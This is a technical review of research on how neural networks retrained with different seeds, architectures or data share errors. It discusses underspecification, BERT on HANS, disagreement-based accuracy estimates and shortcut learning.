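D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explained why retrained models might differ. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with structural failure, in which a model scores better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. In one skin cancer dataset, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so a classifier that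 uses the marks scores better than one that ignores them. Because this advantage is the same in every run, identically trained models should share the defect. Complete confounding, where the proxy and the intended rule always agree in the training data, counts as underspecification, although runs may still agree if training strongly favours one rule.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of images, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds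 of object, so disagreement was a warning sign in this case.

The same figures also imply a large blind spot. Two copies agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, but their average accuracy was only 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. This minimum is the error rate minus the disagreement rate. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier from a single set of pretrained weights. It was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, at 52.0%, and its copies disagreed half as often, but two copies still gave the same wrong answer on at least 22.7% of the images.

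Similar variation appeared in medical and language models. Two classifiers for diabetic eye disease, trained identically except for the seed, gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four camera types in their training data but differed in reliability on a fifth, though only 287 test images came from it. D'Amour and colleagues also produced 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each copy (training it further on a specific task) 20 times. They measured how closely each version's association of professions with women followed the share of women working in those professions. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The seed changed how strongly a version relied on the stereotype, but the correlation was well above zero in every version.

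### One hundred fine-tuned BERT models

In the best-known seed experiment, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On new MNLI examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

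McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that separates understanding of syntax from word matching. HANS targets proxy rules such as answering "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The table shows seven of the 15 categories in which such rules give the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
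|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 5% | 2% |
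| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The runs' scores vary widely on the first two categories. If one run scores 66% on swapped subjects and objects and another scores 0%, they disagree on 66% of the examples. On the last five categories, none of the 100 runs scored above 5%. The passive sentences in the third row show the shared wrong rule most clearly. When the second sentence did follow from a passive sentence, every run scored at least 99%, so the runs were answering "implied" to almost every passive pair, whatever its meaning. Their mean accuracy on the misleading passives was 1%, so two runs disagreed on at most about 2% of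 them on average. A monitor that looks for disagreement between these models would flag many swapped sentences but almost no passives.

The runs also shared errors on ordinary data. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, and all were wrong on 526 (5.4%). Some of those 526 are probably mislabeled, as McCoy and colleagues point out, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. In some, the two sentences share many words but the first doesn't imply the second, which they take as further evidence that the models had adopted the word-matching rule.

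Researchers partly understand why runs diverge on some categories. *BERTs of a feather* attributes the variation to many local minima, which are solutions that fit the training data about equally well and that training cannot improve by small steps. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues studied the same 100 models in 2022 and found that those that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lay in separate basins from those that failed. Basins are regions of low training error with higher error between them. The basin a run ended up in depended on the seed. But for passives, every basin the runs reached led to the same mistake.

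### When disagreement equals error

If the rate at which two models disagree matched their error rate, engineers could measure accuracy without labels. Nakkiran and Bansal found such a match for pairs of networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) built on that result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, reporting that the match nearly holds for image classifiers even when the two networks train on the same data and differ only in their seeds.

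They also proved a condition under which the match holds on average. Consider all the inputs in a yes-or-no task for which a share $q$ of runs answer "yes". Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. The ensemble is calibrated if the true answer is "yes" for exactly a share $q$ of these inputs. Runs are wrong with probability $1-q$ on the inputs where the answer is "yes", and with probability $q$ on the rest, so the error rate is

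$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

which equals the disagreement rate. With $q = 0.8$, for example, both come to 32%. Because this holds at every value of $q$, it holds over all inputs together. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes, and it applies to shifted inputs too, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on them.

That condition rules out the blind spot by assumption. If all runs answer "yes", then $q$ is 1, and calibration requires "yes" to be the right answer every time. Ten classifiers that have all learned "grass means cow" violate the condition on photographs of cows on beaches. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration in a new setting requires labelled data, which defeats the purpose of the method, but they suggest that one may be able to assume calibration on data from the training source.

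A match between disagreement and error does not prove that the ensemble is calibrated either. Suppose that every run fails on 5% of inputs, that each run independently fails 10% of the time on another 62.5%, and that no run fails on the rest. The error rate is 5% + 6.25% = 11.25%. Two runs disagree on 18% of the second group and nowhere else. The disagreement rate is therefore also 11.25%, even though all runs fail together on 5% of inputs.

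Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement between two networks matched their average error most closely when the networks were trained on different data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average error was about 0.68 in every comparison. Disagreement was 0.70 between networks trained on different images, but 0.59 between networks that saw the same images and differed only in their initial weights or only in the order of the images. Sharing training data therefore made disagreement underestimate the error.

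They also tested networks on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one style, the match often held on another style but failed badly in some cases. The table compares these results with those of the earlier experiments. The last column gives the error rate minus the disagreement rate, which is the smallest possible share of inputs on which two runs give the same wrong answer.

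| Training and test data | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong answer, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, different images | 68% | 70% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, different order only | 68% | 59% | 9% | Jiang and colleagues |
| MNLI | 16% | 7% | 9% | McCoy and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 24% | 16% | 8% | D'Amour and colleagues |
| Cartoons, tested on art | 26% | 25% | 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
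| Photographs, tested on cartoons | 67% | 21% | 46% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Photographs, tested on sketches | 72% | 25% | 47% | Jiang and colleagues |

The networks moved from photographs to cartoons had more than twice the error rate of those moved from cartoons to art, but their disagreement was lower, at 21% compared with 25%. An engineer without labels would therefore conclude that the photograph-to-cartoon networks were slightly more reliable. Their disagreement had risen from 3% on new photographs to 21% on cartoons, which indicated that something had changed but greatly understated the loss of accuracy.

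In the MNLI and ImageNet rows, disagreement was well below the error rate even though the test and training examples came from the same source. This also casts doubt on the assumption that models are calibrated on familiar data.

### Disagreement and confidence on shifted inputs

Even where disagreement rises on shifted inputs, it may add little to what a single model's confidence already indicates. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability given to class $c$. For $M$ members with average prediction $\bar{p}$,

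$$U(\bar{p}) = \mathrm{Var} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty of the individual members. The variance term, summed over the classes, measures disagreement, as the entropy-based score does. It is zero when all ten cow classifiers make the same prediction and large when confident members disagree, a warning sign that is not available from a single model.

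Abe and colleagues looked for this warning in 13 ensembles of five networks each, ten trained on CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100) and three on ImageNet. As in earlier work, the variance was higher on shifted images. But when they compared shifted and familiar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly identical, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen mainly because each member was less certain on its own. Abe and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, does produce more variance on shifted inputs even after this adjustment.

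The shifted images were new photographs, images from a similar dataset, and artificially corrupted copies, so the result does not directly cover data with a planted proxy rule. It is also an average, which could hide a small group of inputs on which confident members disagree. Still, it weakens the case for relying on different seeds. If members that are confident on a shifted input disagree no more than they would on a familiar one, retraining with a new seed offers little protection against confident shared errors.

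A single wider network also had almost the same average scores as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks on both familiar and shifted images, so the gain in accuracy was not special to ensembles. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images (the correlation between the improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones). Abe and colleagues warn that assuming ensemble diversity reliably measures uncertainty is dangerous when nobody knows the right answers.

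### Language models trained with different seeds

These results date from 2019 to 2022 and concern image classifiers and early language models. More recent studies find that language models trained from different seeds behave mostly alike on ordinary text, but can still generalize very differently when the task changes.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give the clearest evidence for scatter. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code, so the models had to infer the cities' locations. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in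 the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed the two groups.

The 278 models had nearly the same pretraining loss, within a 5% band, and the median model scored 89% on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 models stayed below about 20%, which Yang and Park count as a failure to generalize. Only 15 models reached 30%, so an engineer who trained ten would have a 57% chance of getting none that did. Pretraining loss did not help identify those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. A monitor could detect the failures only if the failing models gave different wrong angles, and the accuracy figures do not show whether they did.

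Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between failure and success. Building an ensemble by pretraining once and fine-tuning several times takes less compute than repeating the pretraining, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining seeds, which can be larger. The method sometimes works anyway. In the BERT experiment, changing only the fine-tuning seed made results vary widely on some categories.

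Agreement on ordinary text was a poor guide to these differences. Yang and Park found that a model that generalized well and one that did not predicted the same next token (a small unit of text) 81% of the time. Training the weaker model to imitate the stronger one's outputs raised agreement to 83–84%, but its accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at 7%. Training it instead to copy the stronger model's internal representation of the cities raised accuracy to about 28%. Yang and Park found a similar effect in Pythia, a family of real language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters.

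Evidence for convergence comes mainly from the original training task. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with nine new seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from some outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that different runs give to the next token. The runs first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while smaller ones never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words. If the trend with size continues, runs of larger models would disagree less on ordinary text, whether or not their answers were more accurate.

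Runs that behave alike can also differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that runs of the smallest Pythia model with different seeds learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words along very similar paths, although the attention heads (network components) most responsible were in different layers. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), GPT-2 was fine-tuned five times in each of three conditions, and all of these runs shifted its preference between sentence patterns in the predicted direction, while runs in a control condition barely changed it. The largest average effect, 0.73, had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across seeds.

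Fine-tuning on standard benchmarks is less uniform. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of 18.22 across five seeds on one task (a standard deviation of about four percentage points), but only 0.07 on another. Larger models are not always more stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and test error had a standard deviation of 2.24% for the larger model and 0.80% for the smaller. The test examples in these benchmarks resemble the training examples, so the results show how unstable a training recipe is, but not which rule each run applies to shifted inputs.

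No single pattern covers every case, but the direct tests on shifted inputs suggest that runs vary in performance and many fail on the same inputs. In both the city experiment and the BERT experiment, a minority of runs did much better than the rest on some inputs, while most failed. The language models were small by 2026 standards, partly because pretraining a model many times is expensive.

### Errors built into the recipe

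Repeated runs measure how much a training recipe's results vary, and enough runs make the measurement precise. If all 100 runs get an example wrong, as they did for 526 MNLI examples, then at the 95% confidence level a new run would get it right at most 3% of the time. This estimate applies only to runs that change nothing but the seed. The 100 BERT models shared their training data, architecture, objective and pretrained weights, and any of these could be responsible for the failure on passives. For the 526 examples, the labels could also be wrong.

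Identifying the cause requires changing the training recipe. Yang and Park did this by pretraining some models on the city task without any statements linking the Americas to the rest of the world. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above the threshold for failure to generalize, whereas 62 of the 278 models pretrained on mixed statements did. All 25 runs that supplied the missing statements only during fine-tuning also failed. An engineer who had only retrained models without those statements in pretraining would have seen repeated failures, with nothing to indicate that the missing statements were the cause.

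## Comparisons across architectures, training objectives and training data

Other studies compare models that differ in architecture, training objective or training data as well as seed. On standard image benchmarks, changing the architecture or settings usually altered the pattern of errors only slightly. Changing the training data and objective together altered it much more.

### Networks with different designs

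Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They suspected that researchers had been able to reuse the same test photographs for years without overfitting because their models were so similar. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The average pair therefore had an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.6.

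All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the photographs and wrong on the same 4.7%, or about 2,350. Some of those 2,350 may have wrong labels. Still, if the models, whose average error rate was 24%, had failed independently, all 66 would have been wrong on practically none of the photographs.

Networks designed by an automated search were just as similar. Mania and colleagues report that 20 random designs from a search on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and that two designs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images. Agreement by chance would be about 93.8%, so kappa was again about 0.6.

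Similar models are poor checks on each other, even when one is much better than the other. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 classifiers in pairs and counted how often the weaker model was right where the stronger one was wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of the photographs for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. It was rarer in pairs with a larger gap in accuracy.

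Suppose the stronger model is wrong on 24% of photographs and the weaker model is right on only about a fifth of those (5% of all photographs). A model with 70% accuracy and independent errors would be right on 70% of them. When both models are wrong, they may still give different answers, which a monitor would detect.

Geirhos and colleagues found the same similarity on images unlike ordinary photographs. They tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on 160 line drawings, although the two come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Networks from the same family were slightly more consistent with each other on average.

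CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,280 cue-conflict images. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331 on these images. The kappa with a person was only 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

A texture rule shared by all the networks would produce this pattern, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. The high kappas alone do not prove that the networks share a rule, since some images may be harder. But if a network and a person make almost unrelated errors, a person is a much better check on the network than another network.

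### Fifty classifiers with nearly equal accuracy

The models in these studies had mostly been trained to predict the labels of ImageNet photographs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, asked whether this explained the similarity in their errors, since by then there were accurate classifiers trained by different methods. They trained or collected 82 models and compared them with a standard ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.5%. Their main comparison uses the fifty models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that a difference in error patterns could not come from one model simply being better.

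The measure for each pair of models was the share of photographs that exactly one of them got right. At these accuracies, independent errors would give about 36%. A copy of the ResNet-50 with new initial weights gave 8.5%. Changing settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) gave between 8.5% and 11.3% across 26 models, and changing the architecture gave between 10.3% and 14.7% across 17. Two models trained with a different objective on ImageNet gave 12.5% and 12.8%, and four models trained on other data gave between 12.5% and 23.0%. The group averages rise in this order, but the ranges overlap, so the order does not hold for every model.

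The largest value, 23.0%, was for ALIGN, which was trained to match images from the web to their accompanying text. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5%, about the same as the ResNet-50's. On about 11% of all photographs, ALIGN was right and the ResNet-50 was wrong, so ALIGN had the right answer for nearly half of the ResNet-50's errors. In every one of Mania and Sra's pairs, the weaker model was right where the stronger one was wrong on fewer than 9% of photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the outputs of ALIGN and the ResNet-50 and reached 83.4% accuracy, almost seven points above the ResNet-50 alone. Combining the ResNet-50 with its retrained copy gave 77.3%.

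Part of the gain comes from confidence, because the more confident model usually determines the combined answer when the models disagree. In pairs trained on different data, the model that was right tended to be more confident, whereas two copies of the ResNet-50 were about equally confident whichever was right. The published accuracies imply that the combination was right on about 60% of the photographs that only one of the two ResNet-50 copies got right, and on about 80% of those that only one of ALIGN and the ResNet-50 got right.

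Combining two models' outputs can give a right answer that neither model gave, because a class that both ranked second may rank first in the combined output. This was rare, happening on 1.3% of the photographs that both copies of the ResNet-50 got wrong and on 6.8% of those that both the ResNet-50 and CLIP-S got wrong. CLIP-S is an OpenAI model that also learned from images and text from the web.

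The ResNet-50 and CLIP-S specialized in different kinds of photograph, with CLIP-S more confident on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this comes from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI collected separately and in a very different way. Models with different architectures also specialized, but not in any particular group of classes. An image classifier trained on data from a different source may therefore reveal errors in whole subject areas, while one with a different architecture mostly reveals scattered errors.

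Even much weaker models helped if their training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP-S that was 63.3% accurate raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. BiT, which was 82.9% accurate alone, reached 86.7% when combined only with models that were at most 77.4% accurate. This qualifies Mania and Sra's result, which came from classifiers with similar training. A weaker model may still be a useful check if it was trained on different data.

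### Separating the effects of data and objective

These results do not show whether the data or the objective made ALIGN and CLIP so different. The ResNet-50 learned to predict one of 1,000 labels. ALIGN and CLIP were trained on different images and used contrastive learning, which teaches a model to match each image with its own text rather than the text of other images. Their architectures and settings also differed. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that broader changes tend to include the narrower ones, because a new objective or dataset usually works best with an architecture and settings chosen for it.

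A few of the models differed from the ResNet-50 in fewer ways. SimCLR was trained on the same ImageNet photographs but with a contrastive objective, learning to match altered copies of the same image. Exactly one of SimCLR and the ResNet-50 was right on 12.8% of the test photographs. The figure was 12.5% for a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) trained with labels on a larger ImageNet collection. Both values are within the range that a change of architecture alone produced. For the three models that combined web data with the image-text objective, the figures were 16.9%, 21.4% and 23.0%.

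The data and the objective may each have a small effect and reinforce each other. Alternatively, web data may have a large effect that the larger ImageNet collection does not show because it is too similar to ImageNet. The study tested only one or two models for each type of change, which is too few to decide between these explanations. A comparison of SimCLR and CLIP-S, which both learned contrastively but from different data, gives some support to the second. Their specializations also divided between natural subjects and human-made objects, though their architectures differed too. Geirhos and colleagues cite a later study that found surprising similarities between the errors of networks trained with and without labels.

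The labels used in the last step of training matter too. The most distinctive version of ALIGN never trained on ImageNet labels, and classified each photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. A version with a final layer fitted to the ImageNet labels was more accurate, at 84.7%, but its kappa with the ResNet-50 was about 0.47, compared with 0.37 for the first version. Fitting two models to the same labels can therefore reduce their diversity, even if they come from very different sources.

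### Predicting accuracy from agreement

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar inputs against their accuracy on shifted ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. Mania and Sra attribute this to the similarity of the models. They prove that the accuracies must lie near a line if stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do and the shift is not too large. Both conditions are necessary. With a large enough shift, models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on familiar inputs could score 50%, 90% and 90% on shifted ones, even if each still got right everything that the weaker ones did.

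Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of networks often follows almost the same line. An engineer can measure agreement without labels, and so estimate accuracy on shifted inputs in three steps. The engineer first measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer on familiar and on shifted inputs, then fits the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on shifted inputs}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on familiar inputs}) + b,$$

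where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and serves only to straighten the curve. The last step is to apply the same $a$ and $b$ to each model's accuracy on familiar inputs, for which labels exist.

For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to match ImageNet, the fit gave $a = 0.972$ and $b = -0.274$. This predicts 66% accuracy on the new photographs for a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, while the line through the true accuracies predicts 64%. A refined version of the method was wrong by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 points for treating the rate of agreement as the accuracy.

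This method doesn't require the models to be calibrated or to share an architecture, unlike the match between disagreement and error that Jiang and colleagues found for retrained copies. It even worked fairly well with successive checkpoints (saved states) from a single training run, which suggests that the models don't need to be independent.

The method worked well on six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues describe in detail. It did worse on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images and has test images from a hospital absent from the training data, and on iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On Camelyon17, models that were equally accurate on familiar hospitals varied widely in accuracy on the new one. A straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage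 points on both datasets, and on iWildCam the models' average confidence predicted accuracy slightly better. Baek and colleagues recommend checking how scattered the agreement points are, which requires no labels, before trusting the estimate.

A shared wrong rule could pass this check. Suppose that fifty classifiers of varying quality all judge photographs by the background, and that a new test set puts every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The classifiers recognize grass as well as before, so they agree with one another as often as before. The agreement points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy. But a classifier that was right on 90% of the old photographs is now right on 10%, and one that was right on 80% is now right on 20%, so the accuracy points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1.

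Baek and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy followed the same line across the many shifts they tested, but they do not claim that this must always happen. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies realistic conditions under which the usual pattern fails. Its classifiers learned from handwritten digits whose colour tended to go with the label, and from satellite images with a similar misleading cue. Some of the training labels were wrong. When the models fitted these labels exactly, accuracy on shifted inputs no longer rose with accuracy on familiar ones. On the satellite images, the usual pattern returned if the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training early.

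### Generative classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, then chooses the label that makes the given input most probable, allowing for how common each label is. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that the generative objective makes a classifier less likely to rely on a proxy rule.

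Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative classifier that uses the background as a shortcut can label most training photographs correctly and confidently. Its loss on them then falls almost to zero, which leaves little pressure to learn about the animal. A generative classifier has to account for the whole photograph, including the animal, so it continues to learn from every example. The researchers tested this by tracking the gradient, the signal used to update a network's weights. The gradient from examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished in a discriminative classifier of online comments, but not in a generative one.

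For images, the experiments used a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. To classify a photograph, the method adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, the experiments used a small language model that reads the label first and then predicts the words. All models were trained from scratch and compared on five benchmarks. The score on Camelyon17 is accuracy on images from a new hospital. On the other four, it is accuracy on the group of inputs where the model does worst, typically one where the usual shortcut points to the wrong answer.

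| Task | Discriminative | Generative | The two must differ on at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 32.2% | 79.4% | 47.2% |
| Hair colour, with few blond men (CelebA) | 50.5% | 69.4% | 18.9% |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | 78.3% | 90.8% | 12.5% |
| Land use in satellite images (fMoW) | 27.5% | 35.8% | 8.3% |
| Toxic online comments (CivilComments) | 53.3% | 61.4% | 8.1% |

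The last column follows from the accuracies. If one model is right on at least 79.4% of a group and another on 32.2%, they must give different answers on at least 47.2% of it. A monitor that compared a discriminative and a generative classifier would therefore flag at least that share of the bird photographs in the group where the discriminative model did worst. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not how often both models fail on the same photograph.

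Generative classifiers do not always do better. On familiar data, the generative model classified 79.8% of online comments correctly, compared with 90.6% for the discriminative one. On hair colour, it had hardly any advantage over a discriminative model trained on rebalanced data, which classified 68.9% of the worst group correctly. Generative classifiers also require far more computation to classify an image. But using a larger discriminative network did not close the gap on the bird photographs, and training the discriminative model to also predict the text did not help it on the comments.

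Li and colleagues also examined a simplified case with one reliable feature, one shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier ignored the shortcut almost entirely. When that feature varied more, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier tends to rely on whichever feature tracks the label most consistently. This tendency may not help under complete confounding, where the shortcut tracks the label perfectly. If cows vary more in appearance than grass does, a generative classifier could also learn that grass means cow.

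Averaging two models that follow different rules may still give the wrong answer. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with one trained to avoid shortcuts, after adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data. Across eleven natural distribution shifts, the pair averaged 74.5% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the standard model alone and 72.3% for the other.

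The pair did less well on three artificial shifts that reversed the shortcut so that it indicated the wrong label. Its accuracy on these was between those of the two models. Kumar and colleagues explain that when a shortcut is absent, the standard model has low confidence, so the robust model determines the averaged prediction. When the shortcut is reversed, the standard model pulls the average towards the wrong answer. An engineer who compared the two predictions instead of averaging them would still see them disagree in that case.

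### Ranking the sources of diversity

The table ranks changes to the training recipe by how much they lowered kappa with the same ResNet-50. The kappas and the shares of shared errors follow from the accuracies that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues published. If errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 6% of photographs. The comparison with people comes from the cue-conflict images, on which the ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a kappa of 0.71.

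Two models can share a proxy rule even if their kappa on ordinary test photographs is low. ALIGN learned from web images, in which cows presumably also tend to stand on grass, so it may share the rule "grass means cow" with the ResNet-50 even though their kappa is only 0.37. Photographs that would expose the rule are rare in a standard test set. If there were 50 of them among the 50,000, kappa would change by less than 0.01 if the models failed together on all 50 rather than on none.

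| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Kappa | Both wrong | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person instead of a network (cue-conflict images) | 0.07 | not reported | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Web data and image-text objective, no ImageNet labels (two models) | 0.37–0.40 | 13% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Web data and image-text objective, final layer fitted to ImageNet labels (one model) | 0.54 | 15% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
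| Larger ImageNet collection and a transformer architecture (one model) | 0.65 | 17% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Objective, same photographs (two models) | 0.65–0.66 | 18% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Architecture (17 models) | 0.60–0.71 | 17–19% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Settings (26 models) | 0.70–0.77 | 19–20% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |
| Initial weights only (one model) | 0.76 | 19% | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues |

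## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Ordinary test sets contain few photographs that would expose a rule such as "grass means cow." Researchers who build the proxy rule into the data themselves can make as many of these photographs as they like.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, did this by joining images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Each image in their dataset consists of a digit and a photograph. In the 50,000 training images, a zero always comes with a car and a one always comes with a truck, so the two cues are completely confounded. If the intended rule is to name the vehicle and the proxy rule is to read the digit, the rules give these answers:

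| Image | Answer from the vehicle | Answer from the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and car | car | car |
| One and truck | truck | truck |
| One and car | car | truck |
| Zero and truck | truck | car |

Only the first two kinds of image occur in training. To produce the other two at test time, Shah and colleagues kept each photograph and its label but attached a randomly chosen digit. This doesn't affect a network that relies on the vehicle, but one that relies on the digit will be right only when the random digit matches the label, which is half the time. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the digit and randomizing the photograph.

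They trained four standard image networks on three versions of the dataset with different pairs of classes. They scored each network by AUC, which measures how well it ranks images of one class above images of the other, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Every network still scored 1.00 when the photographs were randomized, but the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were randomized. The networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle almost completely. The vehicle was not hard to learn, though, as GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs.

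Randomizing the digits only shuffled the networks' output scores between the two classes. The networks scored 0.5, as they would have by guessing, but they were as confident as before in whichever class the digit indicated. Shah and colleagues warn that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's own outputs may fail for this reason. Checking for disagreement between networks would fail too, because networks that all read the digit give the same answer to every image.

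Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, added two more cues that networks could use, a house number and an item of clothing, so that four parts of each image predicted the label. They trained 32 networks in each of five repetitions. Every network used only the MNIST digit, and none did better than chance when the label depended on any of the other three parts. If the 160 runs were independent, the share of runs that would use another part is at most 1.9% at the 95% confidence level.

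### Simplicity bias and ensembles

Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In their synthetic data, a "linear" feature separates the classes at a single threshold, while in a "slab" feature the classes alternate in bands, so the boundary needs several pieces. Networks trained on data with one linear feature and up to 249 slab features relied entirely on the linear one. When the researchers removed it, the same kinds of network learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues also proved that training leads a network with one hidden layer to use the linear feature on a simplified version of the data.

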